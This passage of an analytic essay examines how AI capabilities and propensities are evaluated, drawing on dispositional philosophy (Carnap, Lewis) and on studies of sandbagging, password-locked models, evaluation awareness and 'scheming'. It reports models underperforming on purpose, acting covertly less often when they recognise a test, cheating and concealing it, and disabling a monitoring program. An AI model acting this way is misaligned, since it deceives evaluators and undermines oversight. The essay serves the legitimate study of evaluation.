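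But both organisations also make claims about the models themselves. OpenAI says that much of Sol's confusion was "not inherent to the model itself". ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only the minimal harness. Each claim depends on what counts as part of the model. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so removing it may be like testing a person who forgets her plan after every move. ARC Prize could reply that choosing what to write down is part of the skill it wants to test.

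More test runs wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about what the name "GPT-6 Astra" should cover. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the answer that gives the higher score, though its argument is sound for customers who will use the model with those features on. A company that connects the model to its own simple software would learn more from the Standard harness score.

### Abilities that a test doesn't bring out

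In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained language models to answer like a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, an ordinary test gave a misleadingly low score. Training on a few good examples was often enough to restore full performance.

If the ordinary test defined the capability, the training would have given these models an ability they lacked. The researchers concluded instead that the models already had the ability before the training. They had good grounds, since they had installed the cue themselves and could use it to get strong answers before any further training.

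An outside evaluator who doesn't know the cue has to rely on how quickly a model improves with training. Suppose two models each score 30% on a chemistry test. After training on the same ten examples, one scores 78% and the other 34%. Ten examples are far too few to teach a whole subject, so the first model probably knew much more chemistry beforehand, even though both had the same score on the original test.

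*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a later study led by AISI, shows that this inference can be difficult. Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and asked a second team to identify those models. The second team couldn't do so reliably. Tests of the models' answers failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently brought out full performance, but it also improved some models that weren't hiding any ability, so improvement alone didn't show that a model had been underperforming.

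These experiments show that two models can have the same score and still differ in a way that evaluators care about. They don't show that ordinary models hide their abilities, because researchers trained these models to do it. A defender of the broad summary view can describe the difference between the two models in terms of further results, namely how each would score after a little training. She then has to say how much training counts as "a little", since enough training could teach almost any model the subject.

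### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is a problem for propensity tests because a model may behave better when it recognises one.

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research ran into this problem in September 2025. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained models to reason about written principles that forbid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then tested the models in more than 180 environments, grouped into 26 evaluations unlike the training material. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

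The propensity for covert action, as measured by these tests, fell by a factor of about 30, but the study couldn't rule out that part of the drop was due to the models' awareness of being evaluated. The models' reasoning often mentioned the evaluation, and experiments indicated that this awareness made covert actions less common and that unawareness made them more common.

Let $u$ be the share of test runs in which a model doesn't recognise the test, and let $r_u$ and $r_a$ be its rates of covert action when it is unaware and aware. The measured rate is

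$$R = u\,r_u + (1-u)\,r_a$$

Suppose a model acts covertly in 8% of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of those it does. If it fails to recognise 5% of the tests, its measured rate of covert action is 0.4%, the same as o3's after training. Its rate in ordinary use would be 8% if it never suspected a test there and the situations were otherwise alike.

Awareness seems unlikely to explain the whole improvement. By the same equation, if training had left $r_u$ and $r_a$ unchanged, the share of unaware runs would have had to fall at least 32-fold to bring o3's rate from 13% to 0.4%. That would require a very large increase in awareness. But evaluators can't observe $u$ directly, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

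Anthropic later reported in its *System Card: Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that some misaligned behaviour increased when its researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests. Apollo was reluctant to rely on GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour because of the same concern, that a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

METR found it reassuring that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. It said it might worry more if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they could have learned to evade detection. If test results defined the propensity to misbehave, less bad behaviour in tests would simply mean a lower propensity, and there would be no such reason to worry.

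METR's reasoning risks making it hard to say what a safe model's results would look like, since frequent misbehaviour would be reassuring and rare misbehaviour would be worrying. METR partly avoids this problem by naming other evidence that matters, such as whether OpenAI monitors its internal use of the model and refrains from training it to produce innocent-looking reasoning. It says checking whether models have merely learned to evade monitoring would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release test doesn't provide.

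All these researchers assume that a propensity concerns what a model does outside recognised tests. A claim about a propensity is therefore a claim about behaviour, and may not refer to anything hidden. But it can't be only about the results of the defining tests, since those results are in doubt.

### When a label says more than the test

Sometimes evaluators describe a behaviour correctly, but critics object to what they call it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to research on AI "scheming", which it describes as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Some researchers took chimpanzees' signs as evidence of grammar, but a closer study of one chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, found that he often repeated what his trainers had just signed.

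In their view, research on scheming also relies too much on striking anecdotes, lacks a strong theory and attributes human traits to models too readily. For example, suppose a tester tells a model to achieve a goal at all costs, and the model switches off a monitoring program that stands in the way. The tester has observed sabotage, but she hasn't shown that the model has a hidden goal of its own, because it may have been following her instruction.

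Summerfield and colleagues assume that "scheming" already has a meaning that includes goals and strategy, and that such tests may fail to establish them. Their objection would make no sense if the word meant only a positive result on the tests.

Researchers who run the tests have some answers. Apollo's *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen and colleagues, 2024) makes a claim about capability, and a model that sabotages its monitoring on instruction is evidently capable of doing so. The paper also reports rare cases in which models schemed after receiving a goal without a strong instruction to pursue it. These cases make the instruction a less complete explanation of the behavior, though their rarity leaves them open to the complaint about anecdotes. The later study by OpenAI and Apollo uses its terms more carefully. It counts covert actions and treats them as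 a proxy for scheming, so the count could be right even if the inference to scheming is wrong.

The tests can also be useful even if the label is wrong. If a model deletes a company's data, the company suffers the same loss whether or not the model was scheming. The label matters more for predicting what the model will do next. If the model was following an instruction, changing the instruction should stop the behaviour, whereas a model with a goal of its own may try again by other means.

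Labels based on personality tests can easily be wrong. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a questionnaire on which people rate statements about themselves from 1 to 5. People's average scores lie between 2.89 and 3.66, depending on the trait. Half of the statements for each trait are scored in reverse, so a person who strongly agrees with both "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet" gets 5 for one and 1 for the other, which averages 3. A language model that gives the same answer to every statement will therefore score 3 on every trait, close to the human average.

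If personality is defined by test results, that model has a fairly typical human personality. Sühr and colleagues reject this conclusion and compare the score to a pulse reading from a heart monitor strapped to a robot arm, though they don't claim to have proved that language models lack personality. They argue that psychologists validated the questionnaire on people, whose answers vary together in certain patterns, so evaluators need to check whether models' answers follow the same patterns. A constant answer would fail that check even though its average looks normal.

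### Did evaluators find errors or change definitions?

A defender of the summary view can say that, in all these cases, evaluators replaced their definitions with better ones and did not discover that they had been wrong about any model. On this account, OpenAI used one definition of coding ability, became dissatisfied with it and chose another.

Some corrections fit this description, such as METR's of March 2026, which removed a penalty that had made the fitted curves too shallow. METR calls the penalty a mistake because the software hadn't been following the method METR described. People can recognise that kind of mistake without supposing that models have a true horizon.

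The redescription works less well for the SWE-bench audits. OpenAI's engineers read each problem and asked whether the tests could reject a correct fix or accept an incorrect one. To answer that, they needed an idea of a correct fix that didn't come from the tests. Without one, they could have noticed that two sets of tests gave different scores, but they would have had no reason to call either set better.

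*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a way to state such a standard, taken from Wallach and colleagues. An evaluator starts with a broad idea such as mathematical ability, turns it into a precise concept for a particular purpose, and only then designs a test and checks it against the concept. A software engineer and a cognitive scientist may need different concepts of mathematical ability and therefore different tests. On this account, a test is better if it fits the stated concept better. The concept needs a meaning apart from the test, but it doesn't have to refer to anything inside the model.

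The defender may prefer to say that a definition is better if it predicts more of what people want to know. A repaired coding benchmark, for example, is better if its scores better predict how models handle a company's code. The broad summary view allows this criterion, and evaluators can check whether a definition meets it. The claim that a test has come closer to a model's "real" ability is of little use unless it changes what people expect the model to do.

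Predicting results more accurately isn't enough to make something a better measure of ability. Suppose the price of using a model predicted its success on a company's code more accurately than any benchmark. The company could sensibly choose models by price, but it wouldn't conclude that price is a better measure of coding ability, or that a coding problem must be faulty because expensive models fail it.

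A faulty item might even improve prediction. Suppose only models trained on an enormous amount of code can reproduce the name `get_annotation`, and those models also write the best code. The item that requires this name could then separate strong models from weak ones better than a fair item would. OpenAI's engineers would still reject it because it marks working code as wrong.

The defender can answer that these predictions are fragile. A developer could halve a model's price without changing the model, or teach a weak model the name by training it on the benchmark. A good measure should still predict well after such changes. This demand is reasonable, and evaluators can test whether a measure meets it by making the changes. But it takes the defender beyond recorded patterns of scores, because she now needs to know what would happen if someone changed the price or the training data. The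 obvious reason to expect the predictions to fail is that neither a low price nor a memorised name makes a model write better code.

METR's treatment of Sol is also hard to describe as replacing one definition with another, since METR rejected all three horizons and had no fourth. The defender can still say that METR rejected them because it didn't expect any of them to predict Sol's performance on other tasks. But this explanation assumes that the horizon is supposed to be about more than the tasks in the suite.

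METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, one of the original study's main authors had "no idea" whether the "true" horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours (METR, 2026). If the horizon were whatever METR's calculation produces, there would be no reason for this doubt. The doubt makes sense if METR's tasks are a sample from a wider range of software work, and more tasks would narrow the interval.

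In the same note, the author takes a different view of much longer horizons. The author says "there is no right answer" to whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with regular feedback from a manager, because METR has no tasks in which a model works with a person over several exchanges. Running the existing tasks more often wouldn't settle the question, since METR would first have to decide what a three-year task involves.

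## What does it add to treat capabilities and propensities as dispositions?

When METR declined to rely on its time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, and when Apollo Research hesitated to trust Astra's low rates of misbehaviour, both wanted to know what a model would do in conditions they hadn't tested. Philosophers call a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions a disposition. A wine glass in a cupboard is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it, even if nobody ever does. Voudouris and colleagues argue that capabilities and propensities are dispositions too. If they are right, a capability claim covers situations in which nobody has run the model, and it may also concern something inside the model.

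### Carnap's burnt match

In *Testability and Meaning* (1936), Carnap asked whether "soluble in water" could mean that a thing dissolves whenever someone puts it into water. Formal logic treats this condition as a material conditional, which is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. Anything that is never put into water therefore counts as soluble. Carnap's example was a wooden match that had been completely burnt without ever being put into water. The definition makes the match soluble, although wood doesn't dissolve.

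An evaluator has the same problem if she defines "able to do arithmetic" as scoring at least 80% on her 100 problems whenever she runs them. If a developer deletes a model before she tests it, the model counts as able to do arithmetic, because she never ran the problems on it. It also counts as unable, if "unable" means scoring below 80% whenever she runs the problems. She could instead define ability as taking the test and passing it, but then every untested model lacks the ability.

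Carnap concluded that no definition of this kind would work. He proposed a weaker rule, which he called a reduction sentence. Leaving out the times of the tests, it has the form

$$T(x)\rightarrow\big(C(x)\leftrightarrow P(x)\big)$$

where $T(x)$ means that model $x$ takes the test, $C(x)$ that it is capable and $P(x)$ that it passes. In words, if a model takes the test, it is capable if and only if it passes. The rule sorts the tested models into capable and incapable, and leaves the untested ones undecided.

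Carnap thought scientists want to leave such cases open until they know more. They can then add another rule without withdrawing the old one. A full definition would settle every case at once, some of them wrongly. For solubility, he suggested adding the law that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Other pieces of wood don't dissolve in water, so by this law the burnt match is insoluble. The solubility of a substance that nobody has ever put into water remains undecided.

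AI evaluators rely on a similar law when they assume that exact copies of a model have the same capabilities. Testing one copy for a capability then settles whether all of them have it, but whether a newly trained model has it stays undecided until someone tests that model or finds a law connecting it with models already tested. Carnap held that people discover these laws in cases where the term already has a meaning, then decide to use the term so that the laws hold in new cases too. On his account, attributing a capability to an untested model is therefore partly a decision about how to use the term for that capability.

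As Lutz recounts in *Two Constants in Carnap’s View on Scientific Theories*, Carnap maintained in 1928 that observation concepts were enough to define every concept of science, but he gave up this view because of terms like "soluble".

Carnap's account still has an awkward implication for some untested models. Suppose a developer trains a model by a new method and deletes it before anyone tests it. If no law connects it with other models, then the account implies that it is neither true nor false that the model could do arithmetic. Most people would say that the model either could or couldn't do arithmetic, and that nobody can now find out which.

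Treating an ability as a disposition makes it a counterfactual claim about what would have happened in a test. On this reading, a deleted model could do arithmetic if it would have passed an arithmetic test had someone given it one. The claim isn't automatically true just because the model was deleted. But nobody can observe a test that didn't take place, so the evidence has to come from other tests and a reason to think they are relevant.

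### Demands and incentives

Voudouris and colleagues adopt the counterfactual reading and replace the single test with a range of conditions. They write the probability of a behaviour as

$$p(v\mid\pi,\theta)$$

where $v$ is the behaviour, $\pi$ stands for the features of the situation that influence it, and $\theta$ stands for the properties of the system that combine with those features to produce the result. For a glass, $v$ is breaking, $\pi$ is mainly the force of the blow, and $\theta$ is whatever in the glass makes it give way. Measuring the disposition means keeping the system the same, changing $\pi$ and recording how the probability of $v$ changes.

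On their account, a capability is a disposition that varies with the demands of a task, such as the number of digits in a sum or the number of weaknesses a hacker must exploit in sequence. A propensity varies with incentives. For example, a model may be more willing to help with something harmful if the prompt presents it as justified, if the user seems vulnerable, or if there is no sign of monitoring, even though none of these changes makes the task easier.

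Distinguishing capabilities from propensities helps explain why a model doesn't do something. If a model produces no working cyberattack, the task may be too hard for it, or it may be disposed to refuse. An evaluator can make the task easier while keeping the incentives the same, then restore the difficulty and change the incentives. If the model produces working attacks only when the task is easier, difficulty was probably the obstacle.

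Demands and incentives are a useful starting point, but some features that an evaluator can change are neither. In experiments with password-locked models, the password made the models answer well without making the questions easier or offering any obvious incentive. Voudouris and colleagues allow for more than two groups, and mention tools, time for deliberation and ambiguous prompts as other features that might matter.

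They also set three requirements for any disposition. It must have a causal basis, meaning properties of the system that combine with properties of the situation to cause the behaviour. It must come in degrees, and it must allow comparisons between systems, even ones that nobody has tested in identical conditions. An evaluator needs evidence that a causal basis exists, but she doesn't have to know how it works. For example, she can find the difficulty at which a model starts to fail without explaining what inside the model causes the failure.

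### Measuring arithmetic in four steps

Voudouris and colleagues describe four steps of measurement and sketch how they would apply to arithmetic. The evaluator first specifies the system. A model with a calculator is a different system from the model alone, just as a glass in a protective box is a different system from the glass alone. She may need to test both, because a glass in a box can still break if shaken hard enough.

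This step is harder in studies of human uplift, where people attempt something dangerous, such as hacking a computer, with a model's help. The outcome also depends on the team's size, skills, motivation and knowledge of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Voudouris and colleagues object that such a result may reflect the team more than the model.

Next, the evaluator proposes which features of a problem cause failure. For arithmetic, these might be the number of steps, digits and carries. The proposal can be useful even if it is wrong. The makers of early thermometers relied on mistaken theories of heat, but they stated their assumptions, so others could correct them.

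She then decides how to measure each feature before she runs the model. If she called a problem hard only because models fail it, she would be using the circular notion of difficulty that Voudouris and colleagues criticise in item response theory. She can easily count steps and digits in advance, but she might need expert ratings for a feature such as depth of reasoning.

The last step is to vary the features systematically and repeat the runs often enough to average out chance. Suppose Model A gives these invented results:

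| | 2-digit numbers | 4-digit numbers | 8-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| 4 steps | 92% | 90% | 86% |
| 8 steps | 50% | 45% | 35% |

Model B has the same results as Model A, but with steps and digits swapped. It solves 95% of the eight-step problems with two-digit numbers, but only 50% of the two-step problems with eight-digit numbers. Both models average 76% over the nine problem types, but a shop that works out long bills from small prices should choose Model B, and a bank that adds pairs of large balances should choose Model A.

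With $s$ steps and $d$ digits, Model A's results follow the equation

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=5-0.6\,s-0.1\,d$$

and Model B's follow the same equation with 0.6 and 0.1 exchanged. The evaluator can now predict results for problems she hasn't tried. On 12-step problems with two-digit numbers, the equations give Model A a success rate of 8% and Model B a rate of 93%. The two averages give no reason to expect any difference.

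Anyone can test the predictions by writing some 12-step problems. If the predictions fail, the equation doesn't hold for problems that long. If problems with a lot of carrying are harder than the equation predicts, the evaluator has to add carrying as a third feature.

Voudouris and colleagues also suggest reporting a limit, such as the largest number of steps at which a model succeeds reliably. If "reliably" means 90% of the time and the numbers have two digits, the limit is four steps for Model A and, by extrapolation, 16 for Model B. Users can understand limits given in steps, and testing a third model wouldn't change them.

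The comparability requirement is easy to meet for one type of problem at a time. An overall ranking in arithmetic would depend on the weight given to each type, just as the firm's ranking depends on the weights given to coding and translation.

### Extrapolating to tests that nobody can run

Some tests are too dangerous to run ethically, such as having a model design a viable virus. Voudouris and colleagues propose studying harmless tasks that share the relevant features and extrapolating from those. They compare this to how engineers estimate a material's tensile strength, the pull it can withstand, without pulling it until it breaks.

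The comparison depends on how much engineers already know about the material. Ordinary and high-strength steel stretch by almost the same amount under a light load, but they break under very different loads. An engineer who knows which steel a bar is made of can use records of earlier samples that broke to estimate the load at which it will break. She can't work that out if she knows only how far the bar stretched.

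The prediction that Model B will solve 93% of 12-step problems has the same weakness. If the model can keep track of at most ten intermediate results, its success rate at 12 steps might be close to zero, and its results up to eight steps could still be the same. To rule this out, the evaluator needs a theory of why extra steps cause failure, or tests beyond eight steps. For a virus or a cyberattack, she may have to rely on the theory alone.

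Voudouris and colleagues accept that the main scientific challenge is finding features common to harmless and dangerous tasks, and say that nobody yet knows which features of mathematical problems make them hard for language models, or which cues most strongly elicit deception. They regard this as work for the field rather than a defect in their account. That is a reasonable defence of the research programme, but it doesn't justify any particular extrapolation.

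Propensities can be even harder to extrapolate than capabilities, because if a model never misbehaves in any situation an evaluator can safely create, the evaluator has no trend to extend.

### The choice of behaviour

Voudouris and colleagues use honesty under pressure as their example of a propensity. The evaluator varies how strongly the user justifies a request, how urgent it seems and whether there are signs of monitoring, then records whether the model gives disallowed procedural advice.

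Giving disallowed advice is different from being dishonest. Suppose a user asks how to open a certain kind of lock, and the developer's rules forbid the answer. One model replies that it knows how but won't say. Another falsely claims that the lock can't be opened without its key. A third breaks the rules and gives accurate instructions. Only the second model lied, and it gave no disallowed advice. So even if an evaluator perfectly measured a model's propensity to give disallowed advice in every condition, that would not be a measure of its honesty.

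All four steps start from a behaviour that has already been chosen, so the dispositional account doesn't remove the problem that Summerfield and colleagues raised about "scheming". But it makes the problem easier to see, because the evaluator has to write down what $v$ is. She can then use a plainer name, such as "gives disallowed advice under pressure", or record false statements instead.

The choice of $v$ also affects the shape of the results. Voudouris and colleagues note that an AI model can be too honest for some tasks as well as too dishonest, so its success may be highest at an intermediate level of honesty. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues allow for this with a bi-logistic model, which, according to *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, generalises the logistic model that researchers use for capabilities.

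As the monitoring cue in the honesty example also shows, the dispositional account lets evaluators make evaluation awareness part of what they measure instead of treating it as a distortion. If a model acts covertly only when it sees no sign of monitoring, its behaviour with and without such signs belongs to its propensity. But an evaluator who removes those signs from a prompt still can't be sure that the model doesn't suspect it is being monitored.

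### Masked and finkish dispositions

A thing can also have a disposition that it wouldn't show in a test. *Teleological Dispositions* uses the example of a poison, which is disposed to kill but won't kill someone who takes the antidote in time. Philosophers say that the antidote masks the disposition. Similarly, a filter that deletes bomb-making instructions from a model's output can mask the model's disposition to give them.

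In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) describes an imaginary machine, the electro-fink, which he credits to the philosopher C. B. Martin. The machine is connected to a wire with no current in it, and makes the wire live as soon as a conductor touches it. So current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, even though the wire isn't live until then. The machine can also run in reverse and switch off a live wire at the moment of contact. Lewis points out that an ordinary circuit breaker does much the same.

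Lewis calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish when put to the test. In his main example, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass and will cast a spell to make it unbreakable if anyone strikes it. The glass would survive a blow, but it is physically identical to the unprotected glasses from the same production line, so Lewis concludes that it is as fragile as they are.

A model could have a finkish disposition to attack if a program monitored its internal activity and altered the model at the first sign of a planned attack. The model would never complete an attack, but only because the program changed it in time.

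Lewis also describes the reverse case, in which a thing lacks a disposition but would gain it when tested. For example, a model that had never seen a certain kind of puzzle could learn the method from ten solved examples in the test prompt, and pass only because of them.

To deal with these cases, Lewis defined dispositions in terms of intrinsic properties. In simplified form, a thing has a disposition if it has an intrinsic property that, if kept for long enough after the stimulus, would combine with the stimulus to cause the response. The sorcerer's glass has such a property and would break if it kept it, but the wire lacks one until something touches it. The property must also include everything the thing itself contributes to causing the response, which excludes things that have only part of what they need before the test.

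Lewis insisted that the property underlying a disposition be intrinsic because of cases like Willie, a weak pacifist whose very big brother makes him dangerous to bother. The danger comes from the brother's disposition, not Willie's. An evaluator who attributes a filter's effect to the model makes the same kind of mistake, and may wrongly expect the model to behave the same way when a customer runs it without the filter.

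Philosophers disagree about whether Lewis succeeded. *Lewis’ Conditional Analysis of Dispositions Revisited and Revised* (2018) accepts that his definition handles finkish cases but argues that it fails for masked ones, such as a poison that keeps its chemistry but doesn't kill because the victim takes an antidote. Lewis answered such cases by stating the condition more carefully, so that a poison is disposed to kill if someone swallows it without its antidote. *Minkish dispositions* argues that other cases also refute Lewis's definition.

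Evaluators often don't need an agreed definition, because they can run a model with and without its filter, or with and without solved examples, and report both results. Lewis's cases matter more for deciding whether a disposition is anything beyond such results.

### Are dispositions just possible outcomes?

A defender of the broad summary view can accept nearly everything so far, because success on 12-step problems and a model's behaviour without a filter are both test results. She may say that a score summarises actual outcomes and a disposition summarises possible ones, so neither involves anything hidden.

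She can describe the sorcerer's glass in this way too. It survives a blow if the sorcerer is watching and breaks if he is asleep, whereas an unbreakable glass survives in both cases. But she then has to explain why the test shows what the glass is like only when the sorcerer is asleep. The natural explanation is that the sorcerer would change the glass if he were watching, and that explanation refers to the glass itself as well as to results.

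Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three theses about dispositions*, argue that every disposition has a causal basis, including dispositions that produce their effects only with some probability. According to Lewis, their argument starts from the claim that if a fragile glass would break when struck, something would cause it to break. The blow can't be the whole cause, because a steel cup would survive the same blow, so some property of the glass must contribute.

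The same reasoning applies to Models A and B. They receive the same eight-step problems with two-digit numbers and run on the same software, but one solves 50% and the other 95%. If the gap persists over thousands of runs, luck is not a plausible explanation, so the models must differ in some way that affects their answers. A complete list of possible outcomes would include the gap but not its cause. As Voudouris and colleagues understand dispositions, saying that a model has one also means saying that such a cause exists.

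This adds only a little content, namely the stronger reading of the Ramsey sentence, on which some property inside the model causes it to pass. Few evaluators would deny that a model's weights and code have such properties. But a single property need not underlie all of a model's arithmetic, since the model might recall some answers and work out others.

Bauer lists several philosophers who hold that pure dispositions, which have no separate basis, are at least possible, while *In defence of causal bases* (2008) argues that all dispositions have one. A language model's dispositions are unlikely to be pure, because developers can change its behaviour by changing its weights.

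The dispute about whether dispositions cause anything matters more for evaluation. The philosopher David Armstrong identified a disposition with its causal basis, so a glass's fragility helps cause it to break. A drawback is that fragility is then a different property in glass and in china if their structures differ. Prior and colleagues hold that a disposition is distinct from its basis and has no effects of its own. On their view, as Lewis explains it, fragility is the property of having some suitable basis or other, so glass and china can share that property.

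Voudouris and colleagues cite this paper for their three requirements, but only one of them, the causal basis, is among the paper's theses. They also describe a capability as something that explains patterns of performance. If Prior and colleagues are right, "Model B solved the problem because it is good at long calculations" doesn't identify the cause of Model B's success. It means only that some lasting property of Model B was involved, which still rules out a lucky guess.

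To learn whether a model recalls sums or calculates them, an evaluator has to do more than vary the problems. Suppose one model recalls stored sums and another calculates them, but both have the same success rate on every arithmetic problem that anyone could set. If a developer removed the stored sums from both, only the first would get worse. The broad summary view can count that result as one more possible outcome. But it is an outcome for altered models, and the evaluator would have no reason to expect it without some idea of how each model produces its answers.

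## When does success on a test show that a model has the capability?

A model can answer that 23 + 34 is 57 by recalling a stored sum, by calculating, or by following an instruction to reply "57" to everything. Few people would take the last of these as a sign that it can add. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, try to explain the difference. They adapt a philosophical account of human abilities into a conditional analysis of model abilities, which holds roughly that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". "Trying" is a technical term here and doesn't require the model to have intentions.

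### Queries, success conditions and the boundary of the model

Harding and Sharadin illustrate the parts of an evaluation with the example of Kevin, who may be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. An examiner hands him one vase after another. Each vase is a query, meaning an occasion for showing the ability. The success condition is that Kevin's verdict agrees with what the examiner already knows. The lighting and the time he gets with each vase are background conditions.

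In a test of addition, a query is a pair of numbers, such as 23 and 34, and the success condition is that the model gives their sum. To give the pair to a language model, the evaluator has to write it as text, such as "What is 23 + 34?" or "Add 34 to 23". The wording is a background condition because the pair is the same either way. Most success conditions concern only the model's output, but a success condition can also concern its internal processing.

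The evaluator also has to decide what belongs to the model. A language model's core is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or parts of words) and scores every token that could come next. Other software splits the text into tokens and uses the scores to choose the next one. It may also add hidden instructions or block certain replies. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function and treat the rest as background. They regard this as largely a convention, which suits evaluators because they often vary the surrounding software. Under this convention, GPT-6 Astra's very different scores with ARC Prize's two harnesses still belong to one model. But if the surrounding software becomes complex enough, Harding and Sharadin would count the whole system as a new model.

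### Why a benchmark can't define a capability

Harding and Sharadin value benchmarks because a fixed set of queries lets researchers compare results, but they don't think a benchmark can be part of what a capability is. What people mean by a capability depends on where they will use the model. For example, a website for romantic comedies needs a model that can judge reviews of those films, and a benchmark of mostly horror reviews doesn't measure that ability.

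People also attribute to models capabilities that have no benchmark, such as organising one particular user's calendar. Some capabilities may never have a good benchmark, either because nobody can fix in advance what counts as success, as with writing a beautiful poem, or because it would be dangerous to train a model that might have the capability, as with designing a new pathogen.

A definition could get around a missing benchmark by referring to the score a model would get if somebody built one, but the other objections are harder to avoid. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) nevertheless defines capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, and calls it clearly observable and measurable with benchmarks. This definition avoids claims about intent, but under it a model that has memorised the answers has the capability unless the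 protocol rules out memorisation.

### Luck, prompts and coincidence

Harding and Sharadin derive three requirements for an account of capabilities from cases where a simple test gives the wrong result. One is reliability. They imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and one of them is "57", it will answer "57" to 23 + 34 about once in 100,000 attempts. It could produce any answer a real language model can, so a single success is very weak evidence of a capability. How much reliability to require and whether to use an average or a best-of-several score both depend on the purpose. For a harmful capability, even one success may be a concern.

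An account must also distinguish competence from performance. Kevin may misjudge vases in a dark room without losing his ability to recognise forgeries. Similarly, a model may fail because of the prompt. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) used CRUXEval, a benchmark on which models predict the output of short Python programs. They collected inputs that crash the programs, so the right answer is the error's type or message. The benchmark's usual prompt doesn't mention errors. They then tried a prompt that told the model to report any error and gave an example.

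| Model | Correct with usual prompt | Correct with prompt mentioning errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 71.95% | 88.49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.77% | 80.58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.56% | 98.20% |

An evaluator who used only the usual prompt would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5.2 can rarely predict a crash and that GPT-5 Nano is better at it than Gemini 3 Pro. Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing models under the conditions in which each does best, even if that means giving them different prompts.

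A simple definition is that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most machine learning researchers work with this idea, but it also counts coincidental successes. An evaluator could write prompts that contain the answers, such as "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" If every prompt included the correct answer, the model could get every sum right by copying. In another of their examples, the prompt asks for a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happens to output 57. Their non-coincidence requirement is that an account of capabilities explain why such successes aren't evidence that the model can add.

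Success can be coincidental even when the prompt is ordinary. Kevin might have seen all the vases and their labels before. Or he might be sorting worn vases from well-kept ones, in a collection where the worn ones happen to be the forgeries.

### Shortcuts and memorised answers

Evaluators have found real models in both of Kevin's situations. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, then a leading language model, scored about 84% on a standard test. The researchers suspected that BERT was using shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence follows from another if all its words appear there. A model using this shortcut would correctly conclude that "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but would also wrongly conclude that it follows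 from "The actor was paid by the judge". In the training data, 2,158 examples supported this shortcut and only 261 contradicted it.

McCoy and colleagues then wrote sentence pairs for which the shortcuts give the wrong answer. BERT scored 0% when the subject and object changed places, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Guessing would have scored 50%, so BERT was consistently doing something other than inference, and this had scored well on the standard test. After retraining on 30,000 similar examples, BERT did very well on the new pairs, but it still failed on some types of sentence left out of the retraining.

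As an example of memorisation, Harding and Sharadin cite a 2023 study by Kıcıman and colleagues, which found that GPT-4 had largely memorised the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a dataset that tests whether a model can tell which of two variables causes the other. GPT-4's score was therefore weak evidence of whether it could work out causes, although memorising the answers doesn't show that it couldn't. *Causal Parrots* (2023) also notes that the dataset's creators didn't guarantee that all 108 answers were right.

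### Altered versions of known items

Evaluators can change a test's items to find out how much a score depends on those particular items. Spiess and colleagues did this by giving each of 684 CRUXEval programs ten new inputs that didn't cause a crash.

| Model | Original inputs | New inputs | Programs with all ten new inputs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.12% | 79.61% | 56.14% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.78% | 96.61% | 82.75% |
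| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.10% | 99.36% | 97.16% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same on the original inputs but almost 20 points apart on the new ones. The new inputs can't have been much harder in general, because the other two models did about as well on them as on the originals.

Other changes had a similar effect on GPT-5.2. Its accuracy fell to 76.40% when the researchers restructured the code without changing what it does, and to 75.75% when they renamed the variables. It fell to 76.17% even on the original programs and inputs when the researchers prompted it to consider errors and data types. With this prompt, GPT-5.2 also predicted errors that didn't occur, in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right. GPT-5.2 may have memorised answers to the published items and been able to recall them only when the items were in their familiar form, but the study doesn't establish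 this.

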